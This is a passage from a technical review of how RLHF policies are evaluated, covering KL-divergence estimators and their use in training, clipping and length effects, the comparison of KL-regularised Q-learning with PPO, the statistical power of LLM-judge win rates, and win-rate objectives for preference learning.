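Re and colleagues repeated the experiment and reported the spread for single responses to single prompts: 3.32 nats for plain Monte Carlo, 2.05 for the Rao-Blackwellised estimator and 35.67 for k3. Dividing these by the square root of 512 gives roughly the smaller figures of the original experiment. So with several hundred prompts, plain Monte Carlo estimates the KL of a policy like this one to within a few per cent. Using the Rao-Blackwellised estimator helps about as much as doubling the number of samples, which is unlikely to change a ranking unless two policies are very close.

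Its benefit also depends on the models. With responses of up to 256 tokens, it reduced the variance by only 14% for the GPT-2 policy and 23% for Tülu-3, an open chat model with 8 billion parameters. For 12.3% of the Tülu-3 prompts, plain Monte Carlo had the lower variance. Between successive versions of a Gemma-2 model, which were much closer together, the reduction was 89–94%. The gains are therefore smallest for policies far from the reference, where the plain estimate is noisiest.

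Amini and colleagues point out that summing over the full vocabulary does not change how the running time grows, because generating a response already involves computing every token's probability. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient KL Divergence Estimation via Truncated Top-K Integration for Large Language Models*, object that these sums need a prohibitive amount of memory during training, and propose an estimator based on the k most likely tokens. Both can be right, since the first argument concerns only running time. Memory is a smaller problem when measuring a finished policy, because the program doesn't have to store anything for gradients. Plain Monte Carlo is still the usual choice in open-source RLHF libraries, according to *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

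### The estimator inside the training loop

KL estimates also affect which policy training produces, because the algorithm needs the gradient of the KL penalty. Amini and colleagues trained GPT-2 on the same task with RLOO, five times with each estimator. The runs with plain Monte Carlo varied widely in both reward and KL, while the Rao-Blackwellised runs all reached a high reward at a moderate KL.

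They then trained 18 models with each estimator, with β between 0.01 and 0.1, and found the combined frontier, which consists of the models for which no other model had both a higher reward and a lower KL. Models trained with the new estimator made up 76% of this frontier, and 95% of the part below 5 nats. If the estimator made no difference, the expected share would be about half. The share doesn't show how large the advantage was, because a model that is slightly ahead counts as much as one that is far ahead. The algorithm was the same in every run, so a benchmark that compared two algorithms with different KL estimators could easily credit the algorithm for a difference caused by the estimator.

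Some common implementations don't optimise the stated objective. PPO implementations normally subtract the KL estimate from the reward. Others, including the usual versions of GRPO, which is popular for training reasoning models, add the estimate to the loss and differentiate it. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, show that this generally gives the wrong gradient, because it ignores how changing the policy changes which responses it generates. Differentiating k1 gives a gradient that averages to zero, so the penalty adds noise without restraining the policy. Differentiating k3 does restrain the policy, but for a single choice it minimises KL(π_ref ‖ π), the divergence in the opposite direction.

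The reversed penalty has a different optimum, π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (λ − r(y)), where λ makes the probabilities add up to one. In the example with A, B and C at β = 0.2, the optimal policy for the RLHF objective produces the worst response, A, about 0.01% of the time. The optimal policy under the reversed penalty produces it 4.9% of the time and scores 0.06 lower on the RLHF objective, a gap that more training would not close.

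*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) tested the four combinations on 7- and 8-billion-parameter models learning to solve maths problems. Subtracting k1 from the reward, the only combination with an unbiased gradient, was stable and gave better models. Putting k1 in the loss made some runs unstable, and putting k3 in the reward led to collapse. Training with k3 in the loss was stable despite the biased gradient, which may be why the error went unnoticed for so long. The tasks didn't involve preference learning, but the argument about gradients doesn't depend on where the reward comes from. Two papers that both report "β = 0.05" may therefore have optimised different objectives.

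### Clipping trades noise for bias

Another way to reduce noise is to clip: any ℓ above a threshold τ counts as τ, and any ℓ below −τ counts as −τ. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, worked out what this does to the measured objective. With n prompts and K responses to each, and rewards between 0 and 1, the sampling error is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

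(1 + 2βτ) α, where α = √(log(4/δ) / 2n) + √(log(4/δ) / 2nK)

A lower threshold reduces this error, but clipping also changes the quantity being estimated, by up to β times the average amount by which |ℓ| exceeds τ. Drawing more samples does not change this second error.

The sum of the two errors is smallest when a fraction 2α of responses have |ℓ| above the threshold. As the sample grows, α shrinks and the rule clips less. The rule is easy to apply, but it minimises a worst-case bound, which can be far from the actual error. With 512 prompts, one response to each and 95% confidence, it clips 26% of the responses. If ℓ were normally distributed with the mean of 6.69 nats and standard deviation of 3.32 nats that Re and colleagues measured, the threshold would be about 8.8 nats. Clipping would then lower the KL estimate by about half a nat, although the sampling error that clipping is meant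 to control is only about 0.15 nats.

Most large values of ℓ are positive, so clipping lowers the measured KL, most of all for the policies that have moved furthest from the reference policy. With τ at 10, policies at 12 and 30 nats could both appear to be just under 10. Clipping may well be worthwhile to keep training stable, but the published KL should be computed from unclipped ratios.

### Longer responses cost more

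Even a perfect estimate can mislead, because the KL of a response is a sum over its tokens. A policy that writes 100 tokens and differs from the reference by 0.1 nats at each has a KL of 10 nats, while one that writes 30 tokens and differs by 0.3 nats at each has a KL of 9 nats. The first policy seems to have changed more on the usual plot, although its choice of each token has changed much less. If the reference chose between two tokens with equal probability, a policy that differed by 0.1 nats would choose one of them 72% of the time, and a policy that differed by 0.3 nats would choose it 87% of the time.

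The total KL is the right figure because the RLHF objective penalises KL over the whole response. Dividing by length would reverse the order of these two policies. But the total can't show whether a policy's KL is high because its wording changed or because it writes more. This matters on TL;DR, where policies tend to drift towards longer summaries. Reporting the average length alongside the KL would let readers separate the two.

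It also means that a KL budget doesn't carry over from one task to another. Ten nats is a large change in a summary of at most 53 tokens but a small one in a dialogue response of several hundred tokens.

### What an average over prompts can hide

Researchers normally report one KL figure per policy, averaged over the test prompts. Suppose the reward gained on each prompt is the square root of the KL on that prompt. A policy with a KL of 5 nats on every prompt averages a gain of √5 ≈ 2.24. A policy with a KL of 0 on half the prompts and 10 nats on the other half averages only √10 / 2 ≈ 1.58. Both policies appear at 5 nats on the plot, which doesn't show that the weaker one behaves the same as the reference model on half the prompts. Its gold reward may be lower still if 10 nats is past the point of overoptimisation on the other half, even though the average of 5 looks safe.

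An uneven distribution of KL across prompts can be optimal. If the reward gain on a prompt is c√KL, where c differs between prompts, the optimal KL for that prompt is (c / 2β)² nats. At β = 0.25, that is 4 nats where c is 1 and 16 nats where c is 2. A policy that maximises the RLHF objective should therefore have higher KL on prompts where there is more reward to gain. The average KL can't distinguish this from high KL that gains little reward, but the quartiles of KL across prompts, shown with the reward in each group, would give some indication.

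The number of prompts matters more than the number of responses to each. More responses reduce the noise for the prompts already in the sample, but they don't make those prompts more representative. If every response takes the same compute to generate, the bound of Tang, Chen and He is smallest with one response to each of as many prompts as possible. If processing a new prompt takes eight times as much compute as generating another response, the bound is smallest with four responses per prompt.

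### Binning test examples by KL

Training enough policies to trace a frontier takes a lot of compute. A shortcut is to sort one policy's test examples by KL and plot the average reward in each bin. *Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF* (Chang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) used such a plot to compare PPO with the paper's own method, DR-PO. DR-PO modifies PPO so that, during training, the policy continues a human-written summary from a randomly chosen point rather than always writing one from the beginning. In the plot, DR-PO had the higher reward at most levels of KL.

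Binning compares examples within a policy, which is a different matter from comparing policies. For a single prompt, an exactly optimal policy satisfies r = βℓ + β log Z. If the KL of an individual example is simply its ℓ, such a policy always produces a straight line with slope β, and policies trained with different β produce different lines:

| Response | Reward | ℓ under the optimum for β = 1 | ℓ under the optimum for β = 0.5 |
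|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −1.03 | −2.61 |
| B | 1 | −0.03 | −0.61 |
| C | 2 | 0.97 | 1.39 |

Two policies on the ideal frontier, one at 0.32 nats and the other at 0.92, are equally good, but on a binned plot the policy for β = 1 seems to reach a reward of 2 with 0.42 nats less than the other. Using many prompts adds another problem, because each method's bin at, say, 15 nats contains a different set of Reddit posts. One set may be easier to summarise or have longer summaries.

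The averages for whole policies are better evidence for DR-PO. Chang and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on TL;DR with three seeds per method, and had GPT-4 compare 600 summaries with the human-written ones:

| Method | Reward | KL (nats) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | – | 37.3 | 52.6% |
| PPO | 1.17 | 16.3 | 62.3% |
| DR-PO | 1.52 | 16.8 | 70.2% |

DR-PO gained 0.35 more reward than PPO with about half a nat more KL, so it has the higher objective for any β below about 0.67. At β = 0.05, DR-PO's objective is 0.68 and PPO's is 0.35. The table has no reward score for DPO, so its objective can't be compared, but its KL is more than twice PPO's. Since no summary was longer than 53 tokens, DPO's KL averaged at least 0.7 nats per token.

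These figures place each method at only one KL. Another experiment, with one seed, is weak evidence that the advantage holds more widely. When only a quarter of the training responses started from human text, the policy reached a reward of 1.28 at 14.8 nats, while PPO reached 1.14 at 15.1. The policy had a higher reward and a lower KL, but the difference in reward is about as large as the variation between PPO's seeds.

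## KL-regularised Q-learning against PPO: equal on the objective, ahead with the judge

DR-PO reached a higher reward than PPO at almost the same KL, which shows that it optimised better. Brown and colleagues at the University of Cambridge compared PPO with their own algorithm, KL-regularised Q-learning (KLQ), and their result is harder to interpret. KLQ tied with PPO on the RLHF objective and on the reward-KL frontier, but an LLM judge preferred KLQ's responses at every KL coefficient they tried. Either the judge detected a real difference that the other measures did not capture, or the experiment was too small to show that the difference was real.

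### A value function that contains the policy

Q-learning is a family of reinforcement-learning methods that predict how good each available action is and favour those predicted to be best. When a language model writes a response, each action is the choice of the next token. The *action value* Q(s, a) is the expected reward after the policy adds token a to the partial response s, minus β times the expected KL divergence over later tokens.

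A new Q-network would start with random values for tens of thousands of possible tokens, and a policy based on them would write gibberish. KLQ avoids this by starting from the formula for the best policy, applied to one token at a time:

π(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/β)

Here V(s), the *state value*, is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for Q gives

Q(s, a) = β log(π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)) + V(s)

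DPO uses the same rearrangement for whole responses, with a constant for each prompt in place of V. In KLQ, the language model is π and a small added output layer computes V, so there is no separate Q-network. Training starts with π equal to π_ref, which keeps the fine-tuned model's writing ability intact. At that point the logarithm is zero, so every possible next token has the same action value.

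The current policy then writes responses to a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores them. For each token, the program computes the error in its prediction one step ahead:

δ_t = r_(t+1) + V(s_(t+1)) − Q(s_t, a_t)

The reward r is zero except at the end of the response. The training target, called a λ-return, adds up these errors from the current token onwards, giving less weight to later ones:

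G_t = Q(s_t, a_t) + δ_t + λ δ_(t+1) + λ² δ_(t+2) + …

When λ is 1, the intermediate values cancel, and G_t is the response's actual reward minus the KL penalties on the tokens after t. This target is unbiased but noisy. When λ is 0, the target depends only on the next step's estimate, which is less noisy but may be wrong. Brown and colleagues used 0.95.

Finally, the program adjusts the network to reduce (Q − G)², averaged over the tokens. Because Q contains log π, fitting the values changes the policy too. If a token led to a better result than Q predicted, training can raise Q by making that token more likely, raising V, or both.

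The example with responses A, B and C shows why this finds the optimal policy. If each response is a single token, there are no later penalties, so the targets are just the rewards, 0, 1 and 2. With β at 1, the only exact fit has V = log Z ≈ 1.03 and log ratios of −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97, the same log ratios as the optimal policy. Longer responses need repeated rounds because the targets depend on the tokens the current policy generates later in the response.

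### The link to PPO

PPO subtracts the KL penalty from the reward, so its one-step error is r − β log(π/π_ref) + V(s_(t+1)) − V(s_t). Substituting the formula for Q into KLQ's error gives the same expression. Therefore, with the same network and responses, KLQ's target minus its prediction equals PPO's estimated advantage A.

The two algorithms also begin each update in a similar direction. Before the policy has changed, the gradient of KLQ's loss is proportional to −A(β∇log π + ∇V). The first term gives an ordinary policy-gradient step and the second updates the value function. Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017), in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, proved this kind of correspondence for reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus, and found that the entropy-regularised methods did as well as or slightly better than the standard ones on Atari games.

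Brown and colleagues prove a different result, about complete updates. They add a parameter α between 0 and 1 that moves the target only part of the way from the current Q to the full λ-return. If each round minimises the squared error exactly, the resulting policy is the one that maximises

E[(π/π_k) A] − κ KL(π ‖ π_k) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref), where κ = β(1 − α)/α

Here π_k is the policy from the previous round. This is close to a version of PPO that replaces clipping with a KL penalty for moving away from the previous policy, but with the KL divergence taken in the opposite direction.

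The experiments used α = 1, which makes κ zero. The equivalent form of PPO therefore has nothing to keep the new policy close to the previous one, whereas the PPO baseline uses clipping. With β at 0.05, KLQ would have to change a token's log probability by 10 nats to absorb a prediction error of half a point through that probability alone. This would change the probability by a factor of about 22,000, compared with PPO's clipping threshold of 1.2. In practice, the learning rate and the small number of update steps limit KLQ's changes, but the proof does not cover either of these limits.

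The proof also assumes that each round finds the exact minimum for every partial response and every token. The implementation instead makes four passes over a batch of 192 responses, with one gradient step per pass, and all the predictions share one network. The 2017 correspondence doesn't cover this either, because it requires fresh responses after every gradient step. TRL's PPO also rescales its advantages, and KLQ has no equivalent step. The mathematics makes it unsurprising that the two algorithms performed similarly, but it doesn't imply that they should perform equally.

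### Equal reward after short runs

For TL;DR, Brown and colleagues used the supervised and reward models from the 2024 reproduction, both based on Pythia-1B. For HH, they used another fine-tuned Pythia-1B and a reward model based on GPT-2 large. Each run covered 75,000 episodes, or about 390 batches, with β set to 0.05 except when they varied it.

On both tasks, the RLHF objective rose similarly under KLQ and PPO and ended at a similar level, though KLQ was slightly behind at times on HH. The pattern was the same on held-out prompts. With either algorithm, training took 5 hours 16 minutes on TL;DR and about 4 hours 30 minutes on HH.

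The team traced the frontier by varying β and plotting each final policy's average reward on held-out prompts against its KL. The smoothed curves for KLQ and PPO were very similar. Both rose and fell, whereas an ideal frontier would only rise. The team attributed these fluctuations, and most of the difference between the algorithms, to noise in training.

The tie reflects well on KLQ because other people had already tuned the default settings for PPO. In a further test with different learning rates, the default worked well for both methods, and KLQ seemed, if anything, less sensitive to the change. The default λ of 0.95 was also close to the best for KLQ, though a larger search might find better settings.

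But these runs lasted only 75,000 episodes, whereas Hugging Face trained PPO with the same two TL;DR models for a million, at about a fifth of the learning rate. The two methods' scores on the objective could still diverge with longer training, especially if one starts to exploit the reward model sooner. We also can't tell from the tie how large either policy's optimality gap is.

The comparison is also not precise enough to rule out a small lead. In the 2024 reproduction, the 1B reward models' scores had a standard deviation of about 1.7 across validation summaries. If two policies' scores were independent and normally distributed with that spread, a policy with an average reward only 0.3 higher would win 55% of comparisons judged by the reward model. Scores for the same post are usually correlated, so an even smaller lead would probably be enough for that win rate. A difference of that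 size could be hard to see on a noisy frontier.

### How much 32 prompts can show

GPT-4o mini compared the final KLQ and PPO models at each value of β. For each of 32 held-out prompts, it wrote a sentence comparing the two responses and then chose one. It judged each pair in both orders, so each win rate is based on 64 verdicts. KLQ's win rate was higher than PPO's at every value of β on both tasks, and its lead was largest at the higher values on TL;DR. The paper reports these results only in a graph, with 80% intervals.

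*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error for scores of 0 or 1 as √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the average score and n is the number of independent questions. For a win rate near 50% on 32 prompts, this is √(0.25/32) ≈ 0.088, or about 9 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about 17 points either side. An 80% interval extends only about 11 points, but it misses the true value one time in five.

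The level of the interval can decide whether a result looks convincing. If KLQ won on 20 of 32 prompts, or 62.5%, the 80% interval would run from about 51% to 73% and exclude a tie, while the 95% interval would run from about 45% to 78% and include one. These are Jeffreys intervals, which Brown and colleagues also used. They do not depend on the usual normal approximation, so they were a reasonable choice for so few prompts. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that error bars based on that approximation are usually far too narrow for small test sets.

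Judging each pair in both orders gives 64 verdicts on 32 prompts, but the two verdicts on a prompt are not independent. If the judge chooses the same response both times, the second verdict adds no information, and treating all 64 as independent would give a standard error of about 6 points instead of 9. A judge that always chose the response shown first would produce one win and one loss for every pair, so the win rate would be exactly 50% whatever the policies wrote. Miller recommends standard errors that allow for this kind of clustering. The simplest way to do that here is to average the two verdicts on each prompt and calculate the standard error from the 32 averages.

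The number of prompts needed depends on how small a lead the experimenter wants to detect. Miller derives a formula that, for a win rate tested against 50%, becomes approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / δ²

where δ is the lead over 50%. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of a false positive, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real lead. For a true win rate of 55%, δ is 0.05 and n is about 780. The table gives results for other win rates, with the variance adjusted slightly as the win rate moves away from 50%.

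| True win rate | Prompts needed | Chance of detection with 32 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 780 | 8% |
| 60% | 190 | 20% |
| 65% | 85 | 39% |
| 70% | 47 | 63% |
| 75% | 29 | 84% |

With 32 prompts, the experiment could reliably detect only a win rate of about 74% or more, which would be a remarkable lead for an algorithm that ties with PPO on reward. A non-significant result would therefore be weak evidence against KLQ.

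Sampling several responses to each prompt would reduce what *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls *prediction noise*, which comes from the model's random choice of response, but not *data noise*, which comes from the choice of questions. For example, if KLQ's chance of winning varied evenly from 0 to 100% across prompts, 32 prompts would still give a standard error of about 5 points, even with unlimited responses and verdicts.

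### Why agreement across coefficients is weaker than it looks

KLQ's lead at every coefficient is weaker evidence than it seems, because Brown and colleagues used the same 32 prompts for each task at every coefficient, so the results were not independent. If they had been independent and the two algorithms were equally good, KLQ would have led at all of, say, five coefficients only about 3% of the time.

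Reusing prompts matters if each algorithm is better on a different kind of prompt. For example, KLQ might win 85% of the time on long Reddit posts and 15% on short ones. If Reddit had equal numbers of each, the algorithms would be tied overall, but if the 32 posts included more long ones, KLQ would have an advantage at every coefficient. The correlation between the win rates at any two coefficients would be about 0.5, and the chance that all five favour KLQ would rise from one in 32 to about one in six.

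The agreement between the two tasks doesn't have this weakness, since their prompts are different. It is probably the better evidence that the effect is real, although it comes from only two sets of prompts.

Choosing the most impressive coefficient after seeing the results could also mislead an experimenter. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, corrects for this by adjusting the results of all the comparisons together, including those an author might leave out of a paper. If there were five coefficients on each of two tasks, the strongest of the ten results would need at least 25 wins out of 32 to pass Holm's procedure, a standard correction. A simpler test would average KLQ's results on each prompt across all the coefficients and compare the 32 averages with 50%.

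### One run is not the algorithm

Even thousands of prompts would show only that one trained KLQ model beats one trained PPO model. Training again with a different random seed would change the order of the prompts and the sampled responses, among other things, and so produce a different model. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that they could not run many repeats. They ran each algorithm once at each setting, so the spread between seeds is unknown.

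Experiments on other tasks suggest that variation between seeds can be substantial. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) trained a model repeatedly, changing only the seed, and found variation roughly twice the sampling error researchers normally report. *What Broke & Why* (2026) gives a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points between seeds in reinforcement learning. With that much variation, an experimenter needs 16 runs of each method to detect a 5-point gain, 44 for 3 points, and about 99 for 2 points.

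Other researchers have found much less variation. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) reports standard deviations across three seeds of 0.7–1.0 points for 7-billion-parameter models learning to write code and below 0.5 points for 32-billion-parameter models. A handful of runs would be enough if KLQ and PPO were that stable, but they may not be, because these figures also suggest that smaller models vary more, and Pythia-1B is smaller than either.

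The closest evidence comes from Huang and colleagues, who found that two of their four PPO runs at the 1B size overoptimised. Those runs were much longer than the ones in the KLQ experiment, and each seed had its own supervised and reward models, so they probably overstate the variation that Brown's team would have seen. Even so, they show that the team's PPO baseline could have been an unlucky run.

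The different coefficients partly protect against this. Each required a new run of both algorithms, so one bad PPO model could not have caused a lead at every coefficient. This protection is weaker if the runs shared a seed, which happens when users leave TRL's default seed unchanged. Agreement across coefficients is therefore better evidence against an unlucky run than against an unlucky set of prompts.

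### What might explain the lead

KLQ's lead could plausibly be due to chance, especially if it was only a few points for most coefficients. Chance is a less plausible explanation if the lead was large on both tasks.

KLQ-trained models may also write in a style the judge prefers, for example by giving longer responses. The paper doesn't report average response lengths. On TL;DR, the judge is told to consider coverage, so length could affect its verdict, as it may have in the reproduction by Huang and colleagues. TRL rescales advantages and KLQ does not, which might affect length much as reward whitening did in that reproduction.

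The judge may instead be detecting qualities that the reward model misses. On HH, the reward model's name indicates that it was trained for helpfulness, but the judge's instructions also mention honesty, safety and clarity. A policy that refused a few more harmful requests could therefore do better with the judge without earning more reward. On TL;DR, the reproduction's 1B reward models agreed with human labels on only 63% of validation pairs, so two summaries with equal scores could differ considerably in quality. However, Hugging Face's PPO test showed that the reward model does capture some of the qualities that GPT-4o mini favours.

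The judge also compared models at equal β, not equal KL, so PPO may have been closer to overoptimisation even though both algorithms were on the same frontier.

Brown and colleagues suggest that KLQ generalises better because it handles the KL constraint in a more principled way. Since the two algorithms also had similar rewards on held-out prompts, this would have to mean that KLQ gains more real quality for the same proxy reward. That is possible, but the equivalence proof doesn't imply it, and both algorithms calculate the same KL-adjusted advantage.

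The large lead on TL;DR at high KL coefficients partly fits this hypothesis, because the KL penalty matters most there. But a large penalty also keeps both policies close to the same reference model, so their summaries should become more alike and the win rate should approach 50%. KLQ may instead have trained its policy more effectively at high β for reasons unrelated to generalisation. In the gradient of KLQ's loss, the policy's part is multiplied by β and the value function's part is not, so a larger β gives policy learning more weight relative to value learning. PPO's policy loss has no such factor.

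### An experiment to separate the explanations

Chance is the first explanation to test. The experimenter would choose one coefficient in advance and train several pairs of models, each with one KLQ model and one PPO model, using a new seed for each pair. If the win rate varied between pairs with a standard deviation of 5 points, about ten pairs would be enough to detect an average win rate of 55%. At the speed Brown and colleagues report, the 20 TL;DR runs would take about 420 GPU-hours. The judge should compare every pair on the same 1,000 or so new prompts, seeing the two responses in both orders, and the results should be averaged over the orders. With only one pair, the standard error would be more than 5 points even on 1,000 prompts, and nearly all of it would come from the choice of seed.

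If the lead remains, the same models can help explain it. Comparing checkpoints at equal KL would remove any advantage from a difference in divergence. Comparing summaries of equal length, or applying the 2020 study's length correction, would show how much of the lead depends on length. Human judgements on a subset of the prompts could show whether people prefer the same outputs as GPT-4o mini.

Rescoring the summaries with one of the reproduction's 6.9B reward models would test whether the 1B reward model's scores failed to reflect a difference between them. If KLQ also scored higher under the larger model, at equal proxy reward and equal length, it would be much more credible that KLQ generalises better. The experimenter could then remove PPO's advantage rescaling, or limit KLQ's updates by setting α below 1, to find out which difference between the algorithms matters.

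## Win rate as the goal itself, and what LLM judges add to it

KLQ and PPO tied on the RLHF objective, but the judge preferred KLQ's responses more often. Whether KLQ is the better algorithm depends on which measure is the right one for comparing them. In *Preference learning made easy*, Zhang and Ranganath (2025) argue for the win rate. They prove that a broad form of win rate is the only evaluation that follows from preference data alone, and they treat the RLHF objective as one member of a family of win-rate objectives.

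### What the theorem requires

Zhang and Ranganath ask which ways of scoring a policy against an opponent respect preference data, and impose two requirements.

The first condition covers a single prompt, with a policy that always gives one response and an opponent that always gives another. The policy's score must then be an increasing function h of the probability that its response wins. The second condition covers mixtures. If a policy behaves like one model 70% of the time and like another 30% of the time, its score must be 70% of the first model's score plus 30% of the second's. The same rule applies to mixtures of prompts and of opponents.

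Every policy is a mixture of policies that each give a single response, so the two requirements together leave only one form:

score = E[h(P(y ≻ y₀ | x))]

The average runs over prompts x, the policy's responses y and the opponent's responses y₀. When h leaves the probability unchanged, this is the ordinary win rate. Accuracy on a dataset's labelled pairs fails the second requirement, because it weights responses by how often they occur in the dataset instead of how often the policy writes them. This fits Tang and colleagues' finding that such accuracy is a poor indicator of the quality of a policy's responses.

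The function h determines how much each change in probability counts. The ordinary win rate counts a rise from 50% to 60% the same as a rise from 89% to 99%. With the logit, h(p) = log(p/(1 − p)), the second rise counts about six times as much as the first. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the logit of the probability that y beats y₀ is r(x, y) − r(x, y₀). The score is then the policy's average reward minus the opponent's, and the policy can't affect the opponent's average. Maximising average reward is therefore one way of maximising win rate in the broad sense, if people's choices follow Bradley-Terry.

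Without a KL penalty, and again assuming Bradley-Terry, Zhang and Ranganath prove that every choice of h and every opponent leads to the same best policies, those that give only the highest-reward responses. With a penalty, the best policy is

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp(E[h(P(y ≻ y₀ | x))]/β)

and h makes a large difference. In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, the optimum for β = 1 gives response C 53% of the time. If the algorithm instead maximises the ordinary win rate against the reference policy, with the same β and Bradley-Terry choices, the optimum gives C only 26% of the time.

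### DPO and supervised fine-tuning

An objective is easy to use if every improvement in it also improves the win rate, and if its optimum has the highest win rate available. Win-rate objectives have both properties by construction. Adding a KL penalty weakens both properties. An improvement in the objective must then raise the win rate or reduce the divergence, and the optimum has the highest win rate among policies with no greater divergence.

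DPO has the right optimum under the usual assumptions, but a lower DPO loss does not guarantee a better policy. One reason is that the loss is computed on a fixed dataset, so it can miss a shift towards bad responses outside that dataset. Zhang and Ranganath show that the problem remains even with fresh responses and exact preference probabilities. In their example, y₁ beats y₂ 90% of the time, y₂ beats y₃ 60% of the time, and the reference policy gives the three responses with probabilities 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. The table compares two policies with β = 1.

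| Policy | Probabilities of y₁, y₂, y₃ | DPO loss | Win rate against reference | KL (nats) | RLHF objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.60, 0.07, 0.33 | 0.59 | 69% | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| Q | 0.56, 0.43, 0.01 | 0.64 | 71% | 0.86 | 0.77 |

Policy P has the lower DPO loss but is worse on every other measure, including the RLHF objective (with the reward of y₃ set to zero). A developer who picked the checkpoint with the lowest DPO loss would choose P. The differences are small, but they show that the loss can't replace either of the measures in dispute.

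Supervised fine-tuning on preferred responses has a more serious limit. If both responses in each pair come from the starting model, perfect training gives a win rate against that model of

0.5 + 2 × Var(q)

where q is the probability that a given response beats a random one from the same model, and the variance is averaged over prompts. If choices are deterministic and no two responses tie, q is uniformly distributed and its variance is 1/12. The win rate is then two thirds, the same as for best-of-2. Noisier choices reduce it. In the example with responses A, B and C, Bradley-Terry choices give 55%, compared with 63% for the RLHF optimum at β = 1. A stricter filter on the training responses can do better.

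### When the better objective gives the worse model

The experimental results did not follow the theoretical order. Zhang and Ranganath fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B on HH and on OpenAssistant, a set of ranked chat responses. They trained a judge model on the human labels, then used it both to relabel the pairs and to measure win rates against the starting model on 100 test prompts. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO with a large β did about as well as the theory predicted, but RLHF, which they ran with TRL's PPO, fell well short of its prediction.

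They then varied h, β and the source of the preference probabilities. On HH, 15 of the 36 combinations had a win rate below 50%, meaning they did worse than the starting model. No choice of h was consistently best. Giving PPO the judge's exact probabilities should have helped, but it often made the results worse. Training loss, however, was clearly correlated with win rate, and they conclude that successful optimisation matters more than which of these objectives is used.

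One comparison supports them particularly well. Subtracting the reward of a response sampled from the opponent leaves the optimum unchanged but adds noise to training. On HH at β = 0.001, the subtraction lowered the win rate from 70.5% to 51.8%. On OpenAssistant at β = 0.1, however, the version with the subtraction did better.

The setup may also have put PPO at a disadvantage. The team tuned PPO's learning rate only on OpenAssistant and selected checkpoints by policy loss. That loss compares the policy with the one that generated the current batch, so the checkpoint with the lowest loss is not necessarily the best policy.

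### The case for judging the objective

The opposing view is that a developer who chooses a reward and a β has already decided what counts as good, so an algorithm should be judged on how well it achieves that. Korbak and colleagues similarly distinguish between choosing a target and approximating it. A low win rate could mean either that the target was wrong or that the algorithm missed it. For the HH runs with win rates below 50%, Zhang and Ranganath had to look at the training loss as well to tell which had happened.

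The theorem doesn't refute this view, because it covers only evaluations based purely on preference data, and the KL penalty doesn't come from that data. The penalty also fails the mixture requirement. If the reference policy gives two responses equally often, a policy that always gives the first has a KL divergence of log 2, and so does a policy that always gives the second. An equal mixture of these two policies is the reference policy itself, with a divergence of zero. Zhang and Ranganath accept the penalty as protection against errors in the estimated preferences.

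The theorem also does not specify h, and different choices can rank two policies differently. Suppose policy A always earns a reward of 1, while policy B earns 1.2 60% of the time and −1 otherwise. Policy B might be a summariser that is slightly better on most posts and makes up facts on the others. A judge who always picks the response with the higher reward prefers B's response 60% of the time, but B's average reward is only 0.32. If the two policies have the same KL divergence, A's objective is 0.68 higher at every β. At β = 0.05, B would need 13.6 nats less divergence to match A's objective.

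The judge here always correctly picks the response with the higher reward, but its verdicts ignore the margin. A judge that chose with Bradley-Terry probabilities would prefer B's response only 38% of the time, because B is barely favoured where its reward is higher and almost certain to lose where its reward is lower. The logit version gives B a score of −0.68 against A, which equals the difference in average reward. An LLM judge that gives one firm verdict per pair is closer to the first judge. Using its probabilities instead, where available, would recover some of the lost information, but only if they reflect the size of the difference.

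The objective is therefore the better primary measure for comparing optimisers, although a win rate is usually more informative for deciding which model to release. A benchmark that reports only the win rate can score an algorithm higher for taking risks that its objective penalises.

### The choice of opponent

Zhang and Ranganath let the experimenter choose the opponent, and that choice can reverse a ranking. The table shows the win rates of policies A and B against opponents that each earn a fixed reward on every response, with a judge who picks the response with the higher reward.

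| Opponent's reward | Policy A wins | Policy B wins |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 100% | 100% |
| 0 | 100% | 60% |
| 1.1 | 0% | 60% |

Win rate against a very weak opponent doesn't distinguish the policies. Against a mediocre opponent, B loses when it fails, and against a strong one, A's consistency doesn't help it win. These effects are weaker in practice, but still present, because real opponents vary from prompt to prompt and real judges are noisier.

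Direct comparison avoids the need for an outside opponent, but with three or more policies it may not produce a ranking. For example, a third policy C might earn 1.3 in 40% of cases and 0 otherwise, independently of the other policies' results. B beats A 60% of the time, A beats C 60% of the time, and C beats B 64% of the time, so the win rates form a cycle. The reward objective still ranks the policies, because the average rewards are 1 for A, 0.52 for C and 0.32 for B.

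The usual opponents are the Reddit author's summary on TL;DR and the crowdworker's preferred response on HH. They let readers compare papers, at least when the judge is the same, but they also carry over the dataset's errors, so a policy gets a win for beating a preferred response that was wrong. The supervised model is a more natural opponent for testing an optimiser because training started there, but it is often weak, so good policies end up with similarly high win rates. The best way to limit these problems is to use more than one opponent and publish each policy's average reward and KL divergence beside the win rates.

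### P3O and the proxy reward as judge

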